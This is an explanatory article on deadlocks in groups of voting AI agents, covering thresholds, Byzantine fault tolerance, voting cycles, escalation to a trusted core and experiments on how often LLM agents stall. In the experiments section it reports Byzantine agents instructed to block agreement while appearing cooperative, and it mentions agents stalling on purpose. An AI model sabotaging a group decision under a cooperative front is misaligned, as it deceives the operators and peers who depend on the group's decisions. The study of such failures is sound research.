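# Breaking deadlocks in groups of AI agents: escalation to a trusted core or fallback to majority vote

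## What is a governance deadlock in a group of agents?

A group of AI agents that makes decisions jointly is in a governance deadlock when its decision rule has not produced a decision and no further step under that rule will produce one. Human groups can deadlock too, as when a jury is hung or no side in a parliament can assemble a majority. Software agents can deadlock in the same way once their designers make them vote.

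An AI agent here is a program that runs on a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes the agent's work as a loop: it plans a step, acts through the tools that the surrounding software offers, observes the outcome and plans again. The report defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They may do this through messages, calls from one program to another, or shared files that they can edit. Ten running copies of one agent count as ten agents, because each works from its own context.

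Deadlock becomes possible when several agents share a decision that none of them can make alone. It is not a risk when one agent assigns the work and the others return results.

### The parts of a decision rule

Suppose ten agents look after a company's servers and must decide whether to install a software update. Before they can vote, someone has to specify who votes, what they vote on, and what happens if there aren't enough votes.

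| Part of the rule | What it fixes | In the group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Who may vote | The ten agents, one vote each |
| Options | What they may vote for | Install the update, or leave the servers alone |
| Quorum | How many must take part for a vote to count | Seven |
| Threshold | How many votes a proposal needs in order to pass | Seven |
| Deadline | When voting ends | A limit on rounds or on time |
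| Default outcome | What happens if the group decides nothing | The servers stay as they are |

Quorum has another meaning in distributed computing, the study of many machines working as one system. There, a quorum is any set of members large enough to make a decision, so any seven of these ten agents form one.

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *MALLM*, call this kind of rule a decision protocol. It determines when a discussion ends and how the agents' drafts become one decision. Their software for running debates among language-model agents lets users require agreement of over 50%, over 66% or 100%. In a group of ten, these thresholds mean six, seven and ten votes, so seven is an ordinary setting.

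Every threshold creates a blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop any proposal by withholding its votes. If a proposal needs q of N votes, the blocking minority has N − q + 1 members, which here is 10 − 7 + 1 = 4. Those four can block a proposal without voting against it, by staying silent or absent. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes a 1994 study of a citizen task force on public housing that voted with a two-thirds requirement. Its members preferred this method to seeking consensus, which they had tried the year before, but it failed after some of them disrupted the voting with strategic absences.

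Rules without a threshold rarely stall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form of a weighted vote. Each agent i proposes an output oᵢ and carries a weight wᵢ, and the winner is the output with the largest total weight behind it:

o* = arg maxₒ Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[oᵢ = o]

The term in brackets equals 1 if agent i proposed that output and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, an option can win with three votes out of ten if no other option gets more than two, and only an exact tie for first place leaves the group without a winner. A threshold guarantees that any winner has broad support, but there may be no winner.

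### What counts as a deadlock

Suppose six of the ten agents vote to install the update and four vote to leave the servers alone. All have seen the same arguments, none changes its vote however often the round repeats, and the rule provides only for another round, so the group is in a governance deadlock. Much smaller groups can also deadlock. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (2026), a paper on households full of smart objects, describes a deadlock between a phone and a bed that reach opposite conclusions. In a group of two, any rule that requires more than half the votes requires both.

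Slow progress can look like deadlock from outside. If the votes for installing rose from four to five to six over three rounds, a seventh may well come in the next round. Whether the group is deadlocked or just slow depends on what further rounds would do, which an observer can only estimate from the earlier ones.

A group can also fail to decide because its agents switch sides every round and the tally never settles. Computer scientists call this livelock. Unlike in the six-to-four deadlock, another round could still produce seven votes by chance. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a catalogue of faults in recorded agent conversations, lists 834 records in which the group kept switching or splitting among answers without converging on evidence, and 1,913 in which the group agreed too early.

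Programmers use the word "deadlock" on its own for a different problem. Suppose program A has locked a file and is waiting for a second one, while program B has locked the second and is waiting for the first. Neither can continue. An operator can fix this by stopping one program, which releases its file. This wouldn't help the ten agents, because they aren't waiting for a resource, and stopping one of them would only remove a vote.

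Deadlock is hardest to distinguish from a decision to do nothing. If seven agents vote to leave the servers alone, the group has decided. If six vote to install the update and four do not, the servers also stay as they are, but only because no option received the required seven votes and the default took effect. Many rulebooks say that a motion short of its threshold has failed, so they count the six-to-four vote as a decision against the update. This works for proposals that can safely lapse, but it works badly when the default is harmful, for instance if the update closes a security hole.

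Software designers have handled the gap in different ways. Under Kaesberg's voting rules, the agents discuss for three rounds and then vote. A tie leads to another round and another vote, and if the maximum number of rounds passes without a decision, the system adopts the first agent's answer. That last step is a terminal rule, meaning the last rule in a sequence, which always produces an outcome. It formally eliminates deadlock, but the group may end up with an answer that no other agent supported. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) instead describes a protocol that stops if too few agents back the leading verdict and issues an abort with the reason attached. The group still has not decided, but anyone who depends on it can see that and the reason for it.

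### Why seven of ten

The usual reason for choosing seven rather than six comes from distributed computing, where engineers want a group of machines to guarantee both safety and liveness. Safety means that the group never makes conflicting or invalid decisions, and liveness means that it eventually decides. A deadlocked group may be safe because it has decided nothing, but it lacks liveness.

Both guarantees have to hold even if some members misbehave. A Byzantine agent is a member that may behave arbitrarily, for instance by lying or by telling different members different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. A Byzantine agent need not be malicious, and *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) addresses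 software errors as well as attacks.

Now suppose that up to three of the ten agents are Byzantine, and that each agent counts the votes it receives, with no central tally. Three Byzantine agents can then vote twice, telling some agents that they are for installing and others that they are against. If the seven honest agents split four to three, part of the group may count 4 + 3 = 7 votes for installing while another part counts 3 + 3 = 6 for leaving the servers alone. With a threshold of six, both proposals pass, and half the servers get the update.

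A threshold of seven votes prevents two conflicting proposals from both passing. Any two groups of seven drawn from ten agents share at least 2×7 − 10 = 4 members. At most three of those four are Byzantine, so at least one is honest and will not vote for both proposals. With a threshold of six, the two groups may share only 2×6 − 10 = 2 members, both of which may be Byzantine.

Raising the threshold to eight would increase the overlap, but it would also let the three Byzantine agents block any decision by staying silent, because only seven voters would remain. Seven is therefore the only threshold that meets both requirements in this group.

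The general case takes two lines. Let N be the size of the group, f the largest number of Byzantine members it must withstand, and q the threshold. Safety needs an overlap larger than f, so 2q − N ≥ f + 1. Liveness needs a threshold that the others can reach without the Byzantine members, so q ≤ N − f. Putting the largest permitted q into the safety condition gives 2(N − f) − N ≥ f + 1, and hence

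N ≥ 3f + 1.

For f = 3 that means at least ten agents, with q = 2f + 1 = 7. Lamport and colleagues reached the same limit for messages that carry no proof of what the sender told anyone else. They showed that agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so nine generals are too few when three are disloyal, because the other six are exactly two-thirds. The later journal version of *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* gives the same limit for its algorithm, which offers safety and liveness as long as at most (n − 1)/3 of the n machines, rounded down, are faulty.

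If a company runs a reliable vote counter that discards every double vote, six votes are enough to prevent two conflicting winners. Requiring seven still has an advantage, because at least four of any seven votes come from honest agents, and four is a majority of the seven honest agents. Six votes may include only three honest ones. This honest-majority condition, q − f > (N − f)/2, can be rearranged into 2q − N > f, the condition for preventing conflicting winners without a reliable counter.

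Designers sometimes set a lower threshold. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, one setting has ten agents and f = 2, so a verdict needs 2f + 1 = 5 supporters. Two groups of five need not overlap, so one branch of the protocol also requires the leading verdict to be ahead by at least one vote. The paper calls this margin an empirical operating point. A proven guarantee would require a margin larger than f, which here means at least three votes.

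The derivation counts faulty members and assumes that someone can put an upper limit on their number. Both steps are weak when the members are language-model agents. Ten copies of one model are prone to correlated error, the tendency of agents with similar models, training or information to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw in a shared design can repeat identically across a whole population. In a group of ten copies, f may then be ten rather than three.

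The other weakness, which bears directly on deadlock, is that the liveness condition guarantees only that seven honest agents can reach the threshold, not that they will agree. Machines that keep copies of a database accept any valid entry, but agents voting on a software update also judge whether it is wise. Four honest agents who vote against the update block it just as four Byzantine agents would, so the six-to-four split can occur even when every agent is honest.

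### Two ways out

Designers can let such a group escape by changing who decides or how many votes suffice. Escalation passes the undecided matter to a trusted core, a small designated subset of agents or humans with authority to decide what the whole group could not. The core for the server group has four members, three of whom must agree. A fallback majority is a simple majority rule that applies only after a stricter rule has failed. For ten voters, it requires six votes. In the six-to-four case, the fallback installs the update at once, whereas the outcome of escalation depends on who is in the core. If the core consists of four of the ten agents and they keep their votes, 95 of the 210 possible cores would approve the update, 25 would reject it and 90 would deadlock at two against two. A fallback majority can also deadlock, on a five-to-five tie. Both remedies also shift power. A core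 brings centralisation, the movement of effective decision power to fewer members, whether or not they abuse it. Either remedy can make it easier for a party to capture the procedure, meaning to control it for its own ends, because that party needs only three votes in the core or six in the whole group, instead of seven.

The trusted core is unrelated to the "core" in cooperative game theory, which is the set of ways to divide a joint gain so that no subgroup could do better on its own.

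### How common such groups are

Outside research, agents that vote on a joint decision appear to be unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and reported in August 2026 that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Organisations had plenty of agents but were not connecting them on purpose. Assistants working for different employees did interact through shared documents, calendars or code, and coding tools started worker agents under an orchestrator, an agent that delegates sub-tasks to them. In customer service, a router agent might pass a query to a specialist agent, often with only one agent active at a time. None of these arrangements requires a vote. The evidence is thin, since the report's acknowledgements list ten people consulted on industry practice.

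*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is consistent with this, although it does not count voting groups. In 16 of its 20 case studies, agents followed workflows that people had laid out in advance, and 68% of the deployed agents in its survey took fewer than ten steps before a human had to intervene.

Research systems use more varied decision methods, though less varied than one might expect. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 systems and found that most used either a single deciding agent, the most common arrangement, or plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins. One system gave the decision to a small group made up of a planner and observers, an early design similar to the trusted core. The survey counts majority and unanimity rules as plurality voting. Unanimity rules deadlock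 easily and plurality rules hardly ever do, so the survey does not show how many of the systems could deadlock.

A year later, Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found much the same set of methods, including majority votes, judges and consensus. Almost all the papers in that review stop the discussion after a fixed number of rounds. This prevents a stalled debate from continuing, but it also makes stalls easy to overlook.

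*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most recent count of how multi-agent systems are organised, covering work up to May 2026. Among 84 selected works, 18 had a centralised organisation, 13 a hierarchical one, 8 used debate and 4 were swarms, while for 34 the question did not apply. These figures show who directs the work but not which voting rule the agents use, and Zhang cautions against reading them as estimates for the whole field. The survey also reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, says its commercial K2.6 swarm has 300 sub-agents. That swarm descends from a system that Moonshot trained so that one orchestrator directs the other agents.

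## Why do groups of agents fail to decide?

Seven votes out of ten is hard to reach, and that alone explains many stalls. Groups also stall because the question is hard, because votes among three or more options can form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), because some agents never answer, or because nobody knows whose decision it is. The cause affects which remedy can work. Lowering the threshold overcomes a blocking minority, but it also makes cycles more likely, and it doesn't help when every agent is waiting for another to decide.

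### High thresholds and vetoes

With a threshold of seven, any four of the ten agents can stop a proposal, whether they object sincerely or stall on purpose. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of government on this kind of blocking. His *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. No single server agent is a veto player under the rule of seven, because the other nine can supply the seven votes, but all ten would be veto players if the rule required unanimity.

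Tsebelis measures the room for change by the winset of the status quo, the set of alternatives that could defeat the status quo. The winset shrinks as the required majority rises, and it can become empty, in which case no proposal can pass.

Suppose ten agents must decide how many days to test each update before installing it, and a change to the current delay needs seven votes. One agent prefers one day, another two days, and so on up to ten. Each votes for whichever of two delays is closer to its own preference. If the current delay is three days, seven agents will vote to raise it to four. At four days the group gets stuck, because only six agents want a longer delay and only three want a shorter one. It would also be stuck at five, six or seven days. If a change needed six votes, the group would be stuck only at five and six days, and if it needed a unanimous vote, the group would be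 stuck at all ten delays.

The number of veto players matters less than how far apart their views are. If two veto players already have to agree, adding a third whose position lies between theirs has no effect, because it will accept any change that both of them prefer. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A company could therefore give a veto to an extra reviewing agent without causing more deadlocks, if that agent's views fell between those of agents that already had one. An agent with unusual views, however, could block many decisions on its own.

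Tsebelis applies the theory to the United States Senate, which passes laws by simple majority but needs 60 of its 100 votes to end a filibuster (speeches that hold up a bill). Blocking a bill therefore takes 41 senators (100 − 60 + 1), not 40 as he writes. He also cites the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987 and moved the governments of what is now the European Union from unanimity to qualified majorities on many questions. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The governments had also agreed on the single market as a goal, so the voting rule may not be the only cause.

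From the mid-17th century to the late 18th, any deputy in the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth's parliament, the Sejm, could end the session by shouting "I do not allow!" This right was called the liberum veto ("free veto"). Its defenders reasoned that all noblemen were equal, so a majority that overruled even one region's deputy violated that equality. The veto also cancelled everything the session had already passed, because the Sejm treated each session's laws as a single whole.

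About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763. Of these, 53 passed no laws, and one historian attributes 32 of those failures to the veto. Russia and Prussia learned to stop reforms by bribing deputies, and they needed only one, whereas an outsider would need four agents to block a decision in the server group. The constitution of 1791 replaced the veto with majority rule, a few years before the Commonwealth ended.

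When agents vote on a batch of updates as one package, much as the Sejm treated its laws as a whole, four agents that object to one update hold up all the others. With separate votes, they would hold up only the disputed update.

### Honest disagreement

A group can stall without any obstruction if the question is hard enough. Suppose the agents must judge whether the update will break the company's payment system. The question has a right answer, and each agent finds it with a probability of 65%, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k of the ten agents are right is then

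P(k) = C(10, k) · 0.65ᵏ · 0.35¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of ten. For k = 7, for example, there are 120 ways, which gives 120 × 0.0490 × 0.0429 = 0.252, or 25.2%. Adding up the cases gives the possible results of a single vote:

| Agents that are right | Result with a threshold of seven | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 or 10 | Right answer | 25.22 + 17.57 + 7.25 + 1.35 = 51.4% |
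| 4, 5 or 6 | No decision | 6.89 + 15.36 + 23.77 = 46.0% |
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | Wrong answer | 2.6% |

The group therefore stalls nearly half the time, although every agent is honest and does better than chance. When it decides, it is right in 95% of cases, far more often than any single agent.

If the agents' answers varied at random from round to round, each vote would produce a decision 54% of the time, so the group would need fewer than two votes on average. But if the agents have settled views, a group that fails to decide on the first vote will fail on every later one too.

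The stall rate depends heavily on how hard the question is. It falls to 12.0% when agents are right 80% of the time and to 1.3% when they are right 90% of the time, but rises to 65.6% when they are guessing. Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help. A group of 100 agents with 65% accuracy that needs 70 votes would stall about 83% of the time, because in a large group the share of right answers settles near 65%, below the 70% needed.

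These figures assume independent errors, which is unrealistic for ten copies of one model. If all ten always gave the same answer, the group would never stall, but it would be wrong 35% of the time instead of 2.6%. A low stall rate is therefore weak evidence that a group decides well, because its members may share the same mistakes.

Discussion before the vote can also improve or worsen the result. Language-model agents don't seem especially stubborn. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found 456 records with a communication or deliberation failure, only five of which involved agents clinging to incompatible positions despite counterarguments or evidence. Split votes in such groups may result more from hard questions than from stubbornness, though a catalogue of failures isn't enough to establish that.

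### Cycles among three or more options

So far the agents have had two options at a time. With three, a group can pass one proposal after another and still never settle. Suppose the options are to install the update now, to install it next week, or to skip it. The agents rank them as follows:

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Now | Next week | Skip |
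| 3 | Next week | Skip | Now |
| 3 | Skip | Now | Next week |

Seven agents prefer "now" to "next week", seven prefer "next week" to "skip", and six prefer "skip" to "now". With a threshold of six votes, each option loses to another. If the group plans to install the update now, six agents can vote to skip it, then seven can vote to install it next week, and then seven can vote to install it now. This can happen even though each agent's ranking is consistent and hasn't changed. It is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it.

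Designers can stop the cycle by allowing only two votes, but then whoever sets the order of voting can pick the outcome. If the first vote is between "now" and "next week", "now" wins and then loses to "skip". If it is between "next week" and "skip", "next week" wins and then loses to "now". If it is between "skip" and "now", "skip" wins and then loses to "next week".

A threshold of seven breaks this cycle, because the six votes for "skip" over "now" no longer suffice. The group stays with "now", which no other option can defeat. No set of rankings could produce a three-option cycle at this threshold. An agent with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so ten agents supply at most 20 votes. A cycle with seven votes per step would need 21, whereas one with six votes per step needs only 18.

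The same count works for any number of options. A cycle through k options has k steps, of which each agent can support at most k − 1. A cycle is therefore possible only if N(k − 1) ≥ kq, which rearranges to k ≥ N/(N − q). Whenever that condition holds, rotated rankings like those in the table can produce one. The smallest number of options that can form a cycle is thus

⌈N/(N − q)⌉ for q < N,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This is the Nakamura number of the rule. At seven of ten it is ⌈10/3⌉ = 4, and at six of ten it is ⌈10/4⌉ = 3. Lowering the threshold from seven to six therefore admits cycles among three options. The rule of seven isn't immune either. If the company adds a fourth option, such as a trial on one server, a cycle becomes possible at seven votes too.

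*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) credits the formula to work from the 1970s. It defines the Nakamura number as the smallest number of winning coalitions (groups large enough to pass a proposal) that have no member common to all of them. This extends the overlap argument behind the choice of seven from two groups to several. Any three groups of seven agents have at least one member in common, but four such groups may have none.

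The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved the general result in 1979. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) states that a rule leaves at least one option undefeated for every possible set of voter preferences only if there are fewer options than the rule's Nakamura number. The theorem shows when cycles are possible but not how often they occur, which depends on how the agents rank their options.

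A rule can also avoid cycles by making change difficult. Freixas and Kurz note that the Nakamura number is infinite when any member has a veto. Under unanimity, the server agents could never cycle, because a single objection would block the first change. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the risk of cycles but increases the risk that no proposal passes.

### Too few participants

An agent may miss a vote because its program crashed, its connection failed or it ran out of time. The threshold stays at seven however many agents answer, so every absence raises the share of the remaining agents that must agree. The table shows the effect for agents that are right 65% of the time:

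| Absent agents | Votes needed | Share of those present | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 7 of 9 | 78% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 7 of 8 | 88% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 7 of 6 | Impossible | 100% |

With three agents missing, the rule of seven has become unanimity, and each of the other seven has a veto.

Tsebelis describes the same effect in the European Parliament, where some proposals need a majority of all members rather than of those who vote. If a third of the members are away, such a proposal needs votes from three-quarters of those present, and if half are away, it needs votes from all of them. The parliament's leaders responded by concentrating votes on Wednesdays and campaigning against absenteeism.

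A member that always votes against change has much the same effect as an absent one. If the company makes a security agent so cautious that it rejects every update, any update needs seven of the other nine votes. Tsebelis makes this point about parties that oppose every government. He also notes that some French governments early in the Cold War announced they would not count Communist votes in their favour, which raised the share they needed from everyone else.

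The company could fix this by requiring 70% of the votes cast instead of seven votes, so that five votes would be enough when three agents are absent. But the rule would then no longer prevent conflicting decisions if a broken connection split the group in two and each half voted separately. Requiring at least seven agents to vote would prevent that if all agents were honest. The company would still have to decide how long to wait for missing agents, since the others can't easily tell a slow agent from a crashed one.

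Agents can also be present without contributing. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* counts 186 records in which an agent abstained, gave a blank answer or "UNKNOWN", repeated what others had said, or otherwise added little. Only some of these cases would leave the group a vote short, since an agent that repeats others can still vote.

### Different criteria and unclear authority

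Agents can agree on all the facts, and even the goal, and still fail to act. Suppose ten agents all want to install an update. Four will approve only a plan that updates every server at once, so that no two servers run different versions. Another four will approve only a gradual plan, so that a fault would affect just a few servers. The remaining two would accept either. The plans tie at six votes each, and the update isn't installed.

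The agents in this stall agree about what the update does but differ over what makes a plan acceptable, so more testing would not end it. The company could have specified what counts as acceptable before the vote. A vaguely worded question can also cause a stall. If some agents take "Is the update safe?" to mean that it has no known faults, and others take it to mean that the company can reverse it, they are voting on different questions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* lists 98 records in which agents worked from different interpretations of the task, the question or its terms.

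Sometimes no agent calls a vote. Suppose the instructions tell "the responsible agent" to put each update to a vote, and the database agent and the security agent each expect the other to do it. Neither does, so even a threshold of one vote would not help. This stall does resemble the programmers' kind of deadlock, and the company can end it by naming the agent responsible.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, describes a study that supports parts of this account. Cemri and colleagues studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, including ambiguous roles, missing rules for when to stop, conflicting assumptions and incorrect acceptance criteria. Sometimes the wrong agent ended the work too early, so unclear authority can lead to hasty decisions as well as missing ones. Simple changes to prompts or protocols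 did not fix these failures, which suggests that naming a responsible agent may be only part of the solution.

Deference causes trouble even when it is clear who has authority. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents can struggle to judge each other's competence or credibility, so they delegate badly and accept flawed information without question. This is evidence that agents defer to the wrong peer, but not that they often defer in a circle, as the database and security agents do.

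### Why keep a rule that sometimes stalls?

If stalls were the only concern, the company could let one agent decide everything. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) why people reasonably choose more demanding rules. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. A rational member, they argue, would choose the number k that makes the sum of two costs as small as possible:

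total cost(k) = C(k) + D(k)

C(k) is the external cost, the harm a member expects from decisions that others impose. It falls as k rises and reaches zero under unanimity, because nobody consents to being harmed. D(k) is the cost of reaching a decision, such as time spent bargaining. It rises with k, and very steeply near unanimity, because the others then need each member's agreement, so any member can hold out for a larger share of the gains.

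Even a small step down from unanimity weakens such holdouts, because someone else's consent can replace theirs. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where owners of 20% of the nearby properties can block an exception to the zoning rules. A developer there needs the consent of only the other 80%, which is much easier to get than everyone's. An Independent Institute review of Tsebelis's work points out that he follows Buchanan and Tullock, without citing them, in concluding that more veto players make change harder.

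Their account of bargaining fits agents that represent different owners better than ten agents that work for one company and have no gains to divide. For the server group, the cost of reaching a decision consists mainly of stalled votes, and the external cost consists of wrong decisions that the company has to live with. The earlier figures allow a rough comparison between thresholds of six and seven. The higher threshold turns every six-to-four vote into a stall. With agents that are right 65% of the time, this prevents a wrong decision in 6.9% of votes, but it also prevents a right one in 23.8%, so stalls become more frequent by 30.7 percentage points. If right decisions cost nothing, the threshold of seven is worth having when

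6.9 × (cost of a wrong decision) > 30.7 × (cost of a stall),

that is, when a wrong decision costs more than about four and a half times as much as a stall. A faulty update that the company can reverse within minutes may well fall below that ratio, while the deletion of customer records would far exceed it. Buchanan and Tullock likewise reject a single rule for all decisions. They expect people to insist on near-unanimity where a group could take away their property, and to accept less demanding rules for most ordinary public services.

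How much harm a stall does depends on the default outcome. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat a failure to act together as a loss in itself when joint action would have brought benefits. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) takes no general position on whether a system should make change easy, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo. For the server group, a stall over an update that closes a security hole becomes much more harmful once attackers learn of the hole.

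## How often do language-model agents stall in experiments?

Experiments have found stall rates from under 1% to 100%. Agents that answer school maths questions together almost always settle on an answer, while agents with conflicting instructions may never do so. The rate depends on the model, the threshold, and details such as whether the agents speak in turn and what signal ends the discussion.

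### Agreeing on a number

In the simplest test, no agent had a stake in the outcome. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random whole number between 0 and 50 and told the group to settle on one of those numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw all the other proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

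A run counted as valid agreement only if all the honest agents ended on the same number and one of them had started with it. This test is stricter than the rule for ending the game, which would require only seven votes in a group of ten honest agents.

The agents ran on two versions of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The first 600 runs had no Byzantine agents:

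| Runs | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All 600 | 41.6% |
| Smaller model | 15.8% |
| Larger model | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Larger model, told that Byzantine agents may exist | 59.1% |
| Larger model, told that all agents are honest | 75.4% |

Ordinary software could solve this game in two rounds. After the first round, every agent has seen the same list of numbers, so a program could make each one adopt the lowest. The language models had no such rule and were instructed to look at what most agents were proposing and to propose a value that would help. If all the starting numbers differ, no value has a lead, and agents that move at the same time can keep failing to agree. For example, if two agents hold 10 and 20 and each adopts the other's number, they still disagree.

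The last two rows of the table suggest that suspicion alone can cause stalls, since neither set of runs contained a Byzantine agent. The runs without a warning also finished in about half the time. Berdoz and colleagues describe this as the effect of leaving out any mention of Byzantine agents, but the prompt they print states that there are none and adds "trust them!" The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and a prompt that didn't mention Byzantine agents might give a result anywhere in between.

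### Adding agents that want the group to fail

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest agents running on the larger model, with instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. The Byzantine agents were weaker than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem because they had to send the same message to everyone, but a single one still made the success rate collapse. In some configurations, every run timed out. The groups rarely ended on an invalid number, so they mostly kept what distributed computing calls safety but lost liveness, the ability to reach a decision at all.

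Part of the explanation is the blocking arithmetic from earlier sections. If the Byzantine agents never vote to stop, the honest agents have to supply all the votes:

| Byzantine agents | Group size | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The second row shows the server group's rule, which requires seven votes out of ten. With three or four Byzantine agents, a single hesitant honest agent keeps the game going. But the vote counts don't explain why one Byzantine agent did so much damage, since the honest agents then had two votes to spare.

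The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it first said honest agents could win only if *all* agents proposed the same value, and later required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first instruction would never vote to stop while a saboteur kept proposing a different number. The problem isn't confined to one prompt, since *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also reports failures in groups that satisfy N ≥ 3f + 1, where classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists.

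With 25 runs per configuration, the experiments can detect a collapse in the success rate but not small differences, because an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Berdoz and colleagues also tested only one model family and one Byzantine strategy.

### Discussions that end within a turn or two

In another set of experiments, nearly every group reached a decision. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules in groups of three agents running on Meta's Llama 3. The groups answered questions from six standard tests, and the rest of the set-up stayed the same across rules.

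Under the three consensus rules, the agents spoke in turn, and each stated whether it agreed with the previous message. The discussion ended once enough of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, the agents followed the procedure described earlier and first voted after three turns. Every discussion lasted at most five turns.

Consensus took 1.42 turns on average and voting took 3.38. Most of that difference comes from the set-up, because the voting groups could not vote before the third turn. The results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, show how quickly the groups decided once they were allowed to:

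| Rule | Earliest possible decision | Decided at that point | Reached the fifth and last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority consensus | Turn 1 | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| Supermajority consensus | Turn 1 | 79.3% | 0.5% |
| Unanimous consensus | Turn 1 | 59.5% | 2.7% |
| Simple voting (one vote each) | Turn 3 | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Cumulative voting (25 points to divide) | Turn 3 | 94.0% | 0.5% |
| Ranked voting | Turn 3 | 91.2% | 1.0% |
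| Approval voting (any number of votes) | Turn 3 | 26.7% | 59.0% |

The table gives limited evidence about thresholds because, in a group of three, the majority rule (more than 50% of the agents) and the supermajority rule (more than 66%) both require two agents. This would explain why their rows are almost identical. The only test of a higher threshold is the increase from two agents to three, which made groups slower without making many of them stall.

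Approval voting failed in 59% of cases because agents could approve as many answers as they liked and many approved all of them, which produced ties. Such a tie doesn't necessarily mean the agents disagreed. In discussions on another test, their final answers were usually close in meaning, so some groups may have been unable to choose between three versions of the same answer.

The ties coincided with poor results. With the larger Llama model, groups scored 50.2% on MMLU under approval voting and 75.5% under simple voting. A tied group was supposed to adopt the first agent's answer, which should have lowered the score only slightly, since a single agent scored 72.7% on its own. Something else in how undecided cases were handled probably caused the low score.

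Agreeable voters would cause a different problem for the server group. If the company let each agent approve any number of options, ten agreeable agents could give ten votes to installing the update and ten to leaving the servers alone, and both options would pass the threshold of seven. The overlap argument for seven votes assumes that an honest agent won't support two conflicting proposals, but an agent that approves everything will support both, even without malice.

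### Competing interests and conflicting criteria

The agents in the number game and the question tests all wanted the same thing. An older experiment, *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024), gave its agents competing interests. Three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to divide three goods among themselves, and each valued a different good most. Over ten rounds, they exchanged messages, made proposals and voted. An approved proposal stayed in force until another passed. The experiment measured success as the agents' total benefit as a share of the highest possible total.

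| Rule | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Rounds with no change in total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 33.9% | 48.5% | 93.0% |
| Majority | 79.9% | 79.6% | 71.3% |
| Ranked voting | 80.9% | 78.4% | 61.4% |

Unanimity did badly because the groups often failed to approve a first division or to improve on it. The last column doesn't measure stalls directly, since a group that has found a good division also has reason to keep it. Unanimity did protect the worst-off agent, which received 88% as much benefit as the best-off one, compared with 64% under majority rule. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument that unanimity prevents a group from imposing losses on anyone.

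In a second task, the three agents shared the goal of predicting how a person would rate a film. Unanimity performed only slightly worse than majority rule, with an average error after ten rounds of 0.88 rating points compared with 0.86. This suggests that unanimity hurt results in the first task mainly because the agents' interests conflicted, although prediction errors don't measure how often a group stalled.

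Cho and colleagues also found that groups of four did worse than groups of five under majority rule, reaching 65.0% of the possible benefit after ten rounds, compared with 74.6%. Both sizes need three votes for a majority, so a group of five can reach one without two of its members, while a group of four can do without only one. Similarly, the fallback majority in the server group is six votes with ten agents and would still be six with eleven.

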